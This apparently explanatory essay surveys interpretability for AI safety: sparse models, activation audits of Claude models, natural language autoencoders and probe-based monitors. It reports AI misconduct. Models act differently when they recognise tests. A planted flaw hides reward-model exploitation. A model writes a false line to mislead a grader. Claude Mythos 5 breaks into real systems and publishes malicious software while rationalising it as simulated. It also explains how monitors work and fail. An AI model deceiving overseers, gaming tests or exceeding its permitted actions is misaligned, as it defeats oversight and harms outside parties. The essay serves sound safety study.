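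Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both in training and in use. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider improves this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not get beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. The 2026 conference version of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* still describes this as a challenge.

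Later work has examined the remaining weights more closely in models that are not much larger. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed sampled weights from MLP layers one at a time and had a language model describe the contexts in which each removal mattered. They accepted a description only if it reliably accounted for most of the weight's effect on new text. For OpenAI's sparse model, 15% of the non-zero weights passed, compared with 0.4% for Pythia-70m, a small ordinary model. We can learn from a passing description when a weight matters, but not how it works with other weights to produce an answer.

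### Whether large models are within reach

The best reason for optimism is that none of these methods needs a person to read the explanation. ARC wants an algorithm that turns weights into estimates, and the crosscoder recipe would construct proofs automatically. AI systems can already write millions of lines of proofs about ordinary software, so proof length is less of an obstacle than it was in 2024. If ARC's results carry over to trained networks, the advantage over sampling could grow with model width.

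Researchers might also not need to explain the whole model. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with connections that translate between their activations. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark also changed the ordinary model's answer. They suggest using this method to study a narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, in a leading model. Explaining that behaviour alone could support part of a safety case.

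But automation helps only if a short enough explanation or proof exists. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why small errors don't build up across a network's layers. A proof would then have to repeat most of the model's computation or give a useless bound. Gao and colleagues also think capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. The evidence so far gives some support to this worry. A short computer program could perfectly do the task that ARC's 432-parameter model does, yet after considerable effort ARC has explained only five of the model's 16 neurons. Qwen3-32B has about 76 million times as many parameters as that model.

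Even with a complete explanation of a model, we would need a precise claim to prove about it. Gross and colleagues could define the right answer and list every possible input, but a hospital usually can't do either for its future patients.

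## Using internals to audit Claude before release and after incidents

Nobody can yet prove what a large model will do, so developers decide whether to release one based mainly on its test results. Since 2025, Anthropic has also examined its models' activations to check whether good results mean what they seem to mean. This check requires far less than a complete explanation of the model. The best-documented example is in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report Anthropic published with that model in 2025.

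### Tests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised

One of Anthropic's tests uses 100 invented workplace scenarios, called honeypots, that each tempt the model to do something wrong. In one, Claude is an assistant at a company, learns from emails that a compliance scan could expose its own earlier misconduct, and has a chance to delete the evidence. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios, and the later Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none.

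But in more than 80% of the scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 also wrote that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, also could not rule out that Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness" (Fortune, 2025). The hospital would have a similar problem if its 300 test patients looked made up and the model took more care with them than with real ones.

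Anthropic's researchers first compared SAE features at different stages of training. Features labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety" had grown stronger on tests for misbehaviour. On the honeypots, a feature for sinister AI personas and another for attempts to bring out a misaligned AI had grown weaker, which suggests that training had improved the model's behaviour as well as its ability to spot tests.

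They also exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4. For each possible next token, they computed

s_amplified = s_new + α(s_new − s_old)

where s_new and s_old are the scores from the two models. With α = 1, a token that scores 2 in the new model and 1 in the old one gets a 3. The amplified model called the scenarios tests more often and sometimes earlier. In one scenario it did so although Sonnet 4.5 had not, so the model may register that it is in a test without writing it.

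### Suppressing the recognition

To see whether recognition affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed 14 directions in the activations. Ten were SAE features: the four that had grown stronger and six others, such as "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts, for example

v = h("The following is a fictional scenario.") − h("The following is a real scenario.")

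where h is the activation at the prompt's last token. They then subtracted a multiple of the direction at every token.

Suppressing any of the 14 directions made Sonnet 4.5 less likely to write that it was in a test. Suppressing the most effective ones raised the rate of misbehaviour on the honeypots to 8% or 9%. Most of the others left the rate at zero or raised it to between 1% and 5%, so 8% is close to the maximum rather than typical. The effect also varied between tests.

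| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Misbehaviour, normal run | Misbehaviour, directions suppressed | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

For comparison, the researchers repeated the honeypot experiment with ten random SAE features, and none produced a single harmful action. This kind of control, which the preeclampsia experiment on Haiku lacked, makes the result much more convincing. It is a better match for the ten chosen features, which had the same length as the random ones, than for the four directions from prompt pairs, which varied in length. The researchers also picked the steering strength by trial and error, looking for the largest effect that did not garble the text.

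The directions might also mix recognition of tests with ethical restraint, in which case suppressing them would weaken both. Anthropic can't rule this out but thinks it unlikely, because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour. Steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning. In the compliance scenario, the steered model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual when an unsteered model misbehaves.

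The researchers tested whether the four features that had grown stronger also matter on an ordinary run, using 1,000 answers from an earlier version of the model, ten for each honeypot. Among the answers that did not mention a test, these features were only slightly better than chance at predicting which were harmful.

### What the audit could support

The audit was useful because it answered a narrow question. It showed that the 0%, which someone deciding on the release might otherwise have taken at face value, depended partly on the model recognising the test. It also showed that even the most effective suppression left Sonnet 4.5 no worse than Sonnet 4. To learn this, the researchers needed plausible directions, a way to measure behaviour, and controls. They did not need to know how recognition leads to a refusal, and they write that they don't know. It could happen without any scheming,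 because noticing a test might remind the model of its principles.

The audit provides much less evidence about real use. The 8–9% rate was measured in 100 invented scenarios, on an altered model that no customer will use. Subtracting a "fictional" direction can change how the model interprets a scenario, but it does not remove the many other differences between honeypots and real tasks. Anthropic concluded that even a perfect understanding of a model's behaviour in contrived tests would probably not be enough, and called for more realistic tests.

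Researchers can check the steering method on models whose behaviour they already know when they are not being evaluated. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project that makes this possible by training models to act differently during evaluations.

### Turning activations into words

For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers had a good idea of which concept to look for. In many investigations they don't, so Anthropic has developed tools that turn an activation into words without requiring anyone to choose a concept in advance.

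The Jacobian lens assigns scores to words. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here, each entry gives how much one of the model's later numbers changes when one number in an earlier activation changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts:

J̄ = (J₁ + J₂ + … + J_N) / N

Multiplying an activation by J̄ estimates the activation's usual effect on what the model will write later, which can be expressed as scores for words. For example, while a model works out the capital of the state containing Dallas, a good lens should give "Texas" a high score in the middle layers, even if the model answers only "Austin".

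At some positions the rates of change are very noisy and spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens, which sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes an average for each cluster, and combines the averages with learned weights:

J̄ = w₁J̄₁ + w₂J̄₂ + … + w_kJ̄_k

Suppose an entry should be 0.5, and three equally large clusters give 0.5, 0.5 and 5. The ordinary average is 2. If the third cluster gets a weight of zero and the others get a half each, the result is 0.5. In practice, the weights mostly discard bad clusters. The J++ lens also uses a different rule for tracing influence backwards through the layers and removes spurious words.

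Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the new lens found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than its predecessors did. They give no error rate and ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results from a lab meeting. In both versions of the lens, each layer's table is the same for every text, so the readings may be wrong when an activation's effect depends heavily on context.

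The template lens, or T-lens, is simpler. It compares an activation with the average activation just before a given word in a large collection of text. A high score for "perhaps" means the activation resembles those that usually come before "perhaps".

### Descriptions in full sentences

Single words leave a lot to the reader's imagination. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a tool that writes whole paragraphs. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, receives a single activation h and writes a description z. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training makes the average error small:

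L = average of ||h − R(z)||²

Here R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The researchers report the quality of the reconstruction as

1 − L / (average of ||h − h̄||²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. Their NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions miss between a fifth and two-fifths of the variation.

Before reinforcement learning, both models are trained on Claude's summaries of ordinary text, which already gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that the reconstructor can use. The reward does not require a description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without the first stage, the verbaliser produced gibberish while the score went up. To check that the finished NLAs had not developed a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions,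 shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

NLAs have already helped researchers find a fault in Claude's training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case it answered in Russian, and the NLA descriptions repeatedly suggested that the user was really a Russian speaker, even before the word "vodka", the prompt's most obvious cue. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples when they searched the data. Anyone with access to the data can see the mismatched pairs, so the finding doesn't depend on trusting the NLA.

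In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on it. An attribution graph for the same output supported this, showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the question. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but not that it had planned to deceive.

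### When the description is invented

NLAs sometimes make things up. Given a text about Korean historical records, one NLA named a chronicle that the text doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs make false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and that further training did not reduce this rate. Most false claims are at least related to the text, and a claim about the text's general theme is more likely to be true than one about a name or a quotation. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are also more reliable.

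The reconstructor offers a partial check on the claims in a description. If a claim reflects the activation, deleting it should make the reconstruction worse. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to determine whether an individual claim was true.

All these checks concern claims about the text, which a reader can verify by reading it. A claim that the model suspects a test is harder to check because there is nothing to compare it with. The researchers therefore varied how likely the model was to suspect a test and looked at whether the descriptions changed too. When they made test prompts more realistic, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a casual request from someone in a laboratory, the share of descriptions that mentioned a test fell or stayed the same in all eleven evaluations,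 though some of the differences were within the margin of error. Steering Opus 4.6 towards or away from recognising tests also shifted the descriptions in the expected direction.

They then compared evaluations with real use. They sampled 50 random tokens from the model's answers in each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if the description of any of those tokens referred to a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware, and in seven of those ten the model had never mentioned a test in writing. Two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work also counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

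The researchers treat this 4% as the background rate, but with only 50 transcripts the true rate could be as high as about 12%, so a result just above 5% is weak evidence of awareness. Taking 50 descriptions per transcript also magnifies small error rates. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware. The method can also miss awareness. When Opus 4.6 was tested for whether it would resort to blackmail, it wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected that suspicion, because 50 tokens are a small sample of a very long answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model believes anything.

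An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" The training examples pair activations with questions whose answers researchers already know from the original conversation. Oracles are convenient, but their scores shifted by as much as 10% either way when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded a question. When asked why a model had given its answer, one oracle confidently gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. Some versions tried to reproduce the preceding text instead of answering the question.

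An investigator's question can also suggest an answer. When asked whether the model believes its user is Russian, the oracle can answer yes because that sounds plausible. The NLA's description mentioned Russian without anyone asking about it, which makes it better evidence.

### Searching for a planted flaw

To find out whether an audit can detect a real flaw, researchers can plant one and ask someone else to look for it.

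In 2025, Marks and colleagues deliberately trained a hidden flaw into a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained it on documents about a made-up Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases in these systems, such as scoring recipes higher if they included chocolate and scoring answers lower if they advised seeing a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

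Four teams searched for the hidden aim. The three that could examine the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. This shows that access matters, but not how much of the success came from looking inside the model, because those three teams also had the training data.

Bricken and colleagues later gave the task to AI agents. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount, the agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the flawed model, but failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the Oxford study. The successful SAE may have mainly been an indirect way to search the training data for passages that revealed the flaw.

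Fraser-Taliente and colleagues separated the two kinds of access. They trained an NLA and an SAE only on general text, gave both to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and varied which training data the agent could search. The agent could also talk to the flawed model. It succeeded if its report established that the model knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon.

| Data the agent could search | Effect of adding the SAE | Effect of adding the NLA |
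|---|---|---|
| None | no reliable gain | agent can now find the cause |
| First training stage only | no reliable gain | no gain, because search alone works well |
| All stages | no reliable gain | agent succeeds more often |

In a typical success without any training data, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then read the NLA's descriptions of the answer, some of which referred to known biases of reward models. The SAE had features for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea connecting them. Agents also did better with part of the training data than with all of it. They assumed that such a flaw would come from the later stages of training, so they mostly searched the data from those stages when they had it, but the documents about the Oxford study were in the data from the first stage.

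This is the best evidence so far that reading activations can reveal a flaw when nobody has the training data. But the task was easier than a real audit in one important respect, because nobody in a real audit would know which layer to choose. The researchers placed the NLA just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model biases. The output of an NLA placed two-thirds of the way through often mentioned individual biases but never the underlying idea.

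The NLA also started as a copy of the flawed model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned about the Oxford study. Its references to the study may have come from those weights instead of the activation. This hardly matters to an auditor who only wants to find the flaw, but it matters a great deal to someone who uses a description as evidence of what the model was computing at a particular moment.

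There was also only one planted flaw, so running the agent many times shows how reliably it finds that flaw, but not what share of other flaws it would find. The NLA did not help the agents find significantly more of the model's odd habits, either. To measure a detection rate for medical faults, a developer would have to plant many of them, such as a tendency to ignore dialysis, in many models.

### Internals in the audits of 2026

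NLAs became part of Anthropic's pre-release audits in 2026. During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, researchers examined a transcript in which the model had to complete a task without macros. The model used one anyway and added a line to its script saying it had not. The NLA's descriptions referred to a grader and to the false line as a way to mislead that grader, although the model had written nothing about a grader or about misleading one.

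Anyone can check the macro and the false line in the script, but the claim about motive depends on the NLA's description. The researchers tested a similar case in Opus 4.6. They asked it for a random odd number, while its instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than it did after steering in a random direction. This supports the NLA's description of what Opus 4.6 was responding to, but the test used a toy task and a different model.

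The problem that prompted the Sonnet 4.5 audit persists. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's activations appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use, and that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than its predecessors did. So far the effects on its behaviour have been modest.

### What Claude made of the real internet

In July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model wrote throughout that it was in a simulation.

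In its first report, Anthropic largely accepted what Mythos 5 said and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In its later assessment, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on its statements. Its researchers therefore looked at the model's activations to find out whether it had doubts that it did not write down.

One of their two tools, the T-lens, detected words of uncertainty, such as "probably", at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched sentences. The difference points towards hidden doubt, but it is small. If an investigator took equal numbers of positions from both groups, only about 59% of the positions where the T-lens detected such words would come from the sentences about a simulation.

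Mythos 5 referred explicitly to a simulation at 234 of its actions, and at 44 of these (19%) the NLA's descriptions indicated that the environment was real. The researchers counted only cases where the surrounding text didn't question the simulation, since the descriptions might otherwise have repeated that text. But the model had been receiving data from real websites for hours, and the descriptions might reflect that data even if the model hadn't concluded that the environment was real. Running the same analysis on an exercise that really was simulated would show how often the NLA's descriptions wrongly indicate a real environment.

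They also asked Mythos 5 about its situation at many points in the transcript. In 2,430 answers, it described its actions as harmless and its environment as simulated. For 103 of these (4%), the NLA produced descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing" at ten or more tokens and in at least three of five repeated readings. Requiring this repetition guards against a single invented phrase, but not against an error that the NLA makes every time. Anthropic points out that the NLA may only have described the text, since the model was in fact writing an argument for continuing.

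The researchers added a comparison for another of the models, an internal research model. In 225 of 300 answers, this model had said it would not attack a target it knew to be real, but in 210 of those it carried on anyway, usually by arguing that its targets were simulated. Ten of the 210 showed the same signs of rationalisation. The researchers found no reliable signs in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. If they looked only at the remaining 15 answers, that is weak reassurance, because even if the signs were as common there as in the 210, a set of 15 would show none about half the time.

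Anthropic describes the evidence from internals as inconclusive on its own and "weakly suggestive" that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state, which seems right. Experiments on behaviour provided stronger evidence. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the exercise's outputs one at a time, they judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. The model could evidently recognise such signs, but during the incident it made that judgement for only about 1% of its actions.

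The researchers also replayed the transcript from a point just before the model committed to publishing the package. When they added signs that the environment was real, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead about as often. It gave up the plan only when the added text stated unambiguously that the system was on the public internet. This finding is more useful for preventing another incident than knowing whether the model had private doubts, because it shows that doubt alone would not have stopped it.

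Anthropic says it trusts the models' written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less certain about replays and internals. But the written reasoning misled Anthropic in its first report. When the methods agree, as they partly do here, the conclusion doesn't depend on any one of them. METR, an independent evaluator, is now investigating the incidents with access to the transcripts and Anthropic's staff.

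### Release decisions after the incidents

Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits did not warn it of misalignment this serious. None of its tests had combined a cybersecurity exercise, mixed signs about whether the situation was real, and a task with no permitted solution. Reading activations could not make up for this gap, because researchers can only examine a model in situations they have thought to create.

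When Claude Fable 5.1 came out in September 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", citing the incidents. It also simulated the exercises. In one simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model, and Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse. Their system card again has a section on white-box evidence. It also covers sandbox escapes and the publication of harmful software packages, as Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), explains.

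Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment remains low, but describes such ratings as "ultimately a function of vibes". For biological risks, he asks what test result would have changed Anthropic's decision. Developers could answer the same question about internals by stating, before an audit begins, which finding would delay a release. For the honeypots, that finding might be a misbehaviour rate above the previous model's once recognition of the test is suppressed, a standard Sonnet 4.5 would have met.

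## Probes that monitor models in live use

After its release, a model receives requests that auditors didn't anticipate. Developers can't investigate each one the way Anthropic investigated the honeypots, but they can screen them all with a check that takes little compute. Some now do this with probes, the simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers in the late 2010s used probes mainly to find out what information a network contained, such as grammatical categories or the length of a sentence. Google has since put probes into Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Anthropic has built them into the classifiers that screen Claude's conversations for help with weapons. Feature-level knowledge is enough for this because a monitor has to detect a behaviour but doesn't have to explain it.

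### Turning a probe into a monitor

A developer could instead have a second language model read every conversation, but that can double the cost of running the first. A probe adds far less computation because it reuses activations the model already computes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on all layers of a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion.

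Building a probe starts with labelled examples. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind collected harmful requests, ordinary requests, and harmless requests that look harmful. The last group matters because a student asking how a famous data breach worked uses much the same words as someone planning a new one.

A request has many tokens, so the monitor has to combine their scores. The simplest linear probe averages them:

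s = (1/n) Σ_j w·x_j + b

p = σ(s)

Here x_j is the activations at token j, n is the number of tokens, and training sets w and b. An attention probe lets some tokens count more than others:

s = Σ_j α_j (v·x_j) + b, where α_j = exp(q·x_j) / Σ_k exp(q·x_k)

Training now sets q, which determines each token's weight, and v, which determines its score. (Google DeepMind's version first passes the activations through a small MLP and adds up several such sums.)

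The monitor flags a request if p is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but causes more false alarms. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold using separate validation data, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed harmful request.

A check that uses more compute can then handle the doubtful cases. Google DeepMind's design has two thresholds. Requests that score below the lower one pass, those that score above the upper one count as harmful, and a language model classifies the rest.

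### What happened on longer prompts

Kramár and colleagues trained their main probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, and also tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the same requests and classified them directly.

| | Averaging probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
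| **False alarms** | | | | |
| Ordinary short requests | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Ordinary very long prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Missed harmful requests** | | | | |
| Short | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Over several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
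| In very long prompts | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |

The averaging probe missed almost every harmful request in a very long prompt because the harmless tokens far outnumbered the harmful ones. If 200 harmful tokens score +5 each and the other 899,800 tokens score −5 each, the average is −4.998, almost the same as the −5 the prompt would score without the harmful passage. Attention helps only partly. Even if each harmful token gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, the harmful tokens together have only 18% of the total weight, and the combined score is still about −3.2.

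The selected probe avoids this dilution by computing a weighted average within every stretch of ten tokens and keeping the highest result. But a long prompt contains far more stretches, and each one could trigger a false alarm. If each stretch had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would set off the monitor 59% of the time. Kramár and colleagues also tried a variant that keeps the highest-scoring single tokens. It missed none of the harmful requests in very long prompts but flagged 82% of the ordinary ones.

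Training on long prompts also works. An attention probe trained this way missed only 1.3% of the harmful requests in very long prompts, but its training cost 22 times as much.

Some of the test sets are small. The percentages are consistent with 231 very long harmful prompts and only 61 harmless security conversations. The selected probe's 11.5% would then be seven of the 61 conversations, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 22%.

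The selected probe had an overall error, as weighted by the researchers, of 2.6%, close to Gemini 2.5 Flash's 2.0%, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Combining the two gave a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost, though the error bars are wide. People can disguise their requests to evade a monitor, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

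### Scoring Claude's answers as they appear

Google DeepMind's study covers only what users send. Anthropic's monitor also covers Claude's replies, and it has to judge them while they are still incomplete. This makes the training labels hard to use, because people or models label a whole exchange as harmful or harmless, and a harmful exchange may begin with several harmless paragraphs. A probe that learned to classify every token in such an exchange as harmful would also learn to flag similar paragraphs in harmless exchanges.

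Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by weighting the tokens during training. They first average the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger an alarm, and then weight each position's error by

w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

where z_t is the averaged score at position t. A position with a score of 3 gets about 148 times the weight of one with a score of −2. The harmless opening of a harmful exchange therefore hardly counts, while a confident alarm in a harmless exchange counts heavily. Dropping either the averaging or the weighting made the probe worse, and so did using fewer of the model's layers.

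In the full system, the probe scores every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier, which Anthropic made from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, also scores the exchange. The final score is a weighted average, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier.

Anthropic tried this on real traffic in December 2025 in a shadow deployment, which usually means the system scores conversations without acting on the scores. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. The full system needed 3.5% as much computing as Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers, which had no probes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the previous generation added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. If that figure still applies, the new system adds less than 1%.

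The paper also compares the 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for the earlier system, but the probes don't account for most of that drop. Anthropic's table lists rates of 0.073% for its more recent version of the old design and 0.036% for a two-stage system without probes.

The evidence on robustness is similar. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to get past the new system and found one serious weakness, a method that worked on most of the test questions. They had found five in 569,000 attempts on the two-stage system without probes. At that rate, they would find 1.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one doesn't prove that the new system is more robust. But the result suggests that the system with probes offers comparable protection with about an eighth of the computation.

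### Why most alarms are false

Harmful requests are rare, which limits what an alarm can mean. Let π be the share of requests that are harmful, d the share of those that the monitor detects, and f the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are real is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor flags 95% of harmful requests and 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million requests, it would flag 95 of the 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its flags would be correct.

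Detecting every harmful request would raise the share of flags that are correct only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to 49%. Google DeepMind's selected probe detects 91.4% of short harmful requests and has a false-alarm rate of 0.7% on ordinary short ones. At the same base rate, only about one in 78 of its flags would be correct.

The second check makes such a probe usable. If it confirms 95% of the real flags and 1% of the false ones, about 90 real and 10 false flags remain, so nine in ten are now real. This assumes that the probe and the second check make independent mistakes. If the second check tends to make the same mistakes as the probe and confirms 30% of the false flags, only 23% of the remaining flags are real. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate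 classifiers' scores did with each other, so a probe complements a classifier well.

Even so, if one exchange in 10,000 were harmful and Anthropic's system caught them all, four in five of its refusals would be mistakes. That may be acceptable when a mistake only leaves a question unanswered, but its refusals would be a poor basis for closing someone's account.

### Probes on SAE features

The monitors above use raw activations, but probes can also be trained on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared SAE probes with ordinary linear probes for detecting harmful intent in user prompts. The SAE probes did worse on kinds of prompts that were not in the training data. The researchers were testing whether a feature that represents a clear concept could keep working on unfamiliar inputs where an ordinary probe has learned accidental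 cues.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion more broadly. They compared the two kinds of probe on 113 datasets, including in difficult conditions where they had expected SAE features to help. Adding SAE probes to a researcher's usual methods gave no consistent advantage. Simple methods were also about as good as SAEs at finding misleading correlations and poor data. The researchers do not rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks.

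A few results are more favourable. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for features that indicate whether a model can answer a question. On familiar data, the best features were about 80% accurate and ordinary probes about 90%. On unfamiliar data, a few features matched the ordinary probe, and some did well on one dataset where the probe did badly. But a developer would need labelled examples of the unfamiliar data to pick out those features in advance, and could use the same examples to train an ordinary probe.

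*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes earlier comparisons as mixed. It found a different way to improve ordinary probes, by giving the model a prompt about the task before reading its activations. This helped most when training data was scarce or the test inputs were unfamiliar.

One likely reason for the weak results is that SAEs lose information. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data from features they had chosen. Three of four leading types of SAE accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. A probe on raw activations can still use whatever an SAE leaves out.

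### A monitor proposed at Barclays

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026), two researchers at the bank Barclays, chose SAE features anyway. They study AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as a market-data service or a trading system. Before each step, one probe estimates whether the agent needs a tool, and another rates the risk of the next tool call as low, medium or high. The monitor could then allow the step, send it to a person for review, or block it.

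The researchers trained the probes on a public dataset of agent tasks and tested them on held-out steps, then on a different public benchmark without retraining. The table shows how often each kind of probe was right about whether a tool was needed.

| | Ordinary probe | Probe on SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, held-out steps | 81.8% | 75.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B, held-out steps | 81.0% | 71.4% |
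| GPT-OSS 20B, new benchmark | 84.7% | 87.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B, new benchmark | 81.9% | 77.7% |

Tatsat and Shater accept the lower accuracy on held-out steps because an auditor can see which features contributed to a warning. How much this helps depends on the features. Several of the features that best predict risk in Gemma respond to passwords and logins, which an auditor would find informative. The features that best predict the need for a tool have labels such as "numerical values, sequences" and "legal and formal language", which explain little. The researchers also switched off top features and found that the probe's prediction often changed for GPT-OSS but hardly ever for Gemma. They point out that this test shows what the probe relies on, not what causes the agent to call a tool.

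The risk probe's accuracy makes it look better than it is. It was right on 90.3% of GPT-OSS's tool calls, but rating every call as low-risk would have been right on 88.8%, because 876 of the 987 calls were low-risk. The probe missed 20 of the 69 high-risk calls. On the new benchmark, it rated all five steps of a trading task as high-risk, including a look-up of account information. The labels are also rough, since they come largely from keywords in the tools' names.

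The monitor appears to be a proposal, not something the bank relies on. Mannix (2026) calls it a "research setup" in *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue*, and Tatsat and Shater say they envisage its use in deployment. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Tatsat and Shater (2025) wrote that mechanistic interpretability was "not yet widely adopted".

### What a measured monitor can assure

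A developer can put a monitor's error rates into a safety case. For example, Google DeepMind could claim that its selected probe misses about 3% of harmful cybersecurity requests in very long prompts and flags about 1.2% of ordinary ones. A reviewer can check this claim without tracing a circuit or trusting a feature's label. The claim holds only for one threshold, for inputs like those in the test, and for the model whose activations were used to train the probe. If the developer retrains the model, someone has to measure the probe's error rates again.

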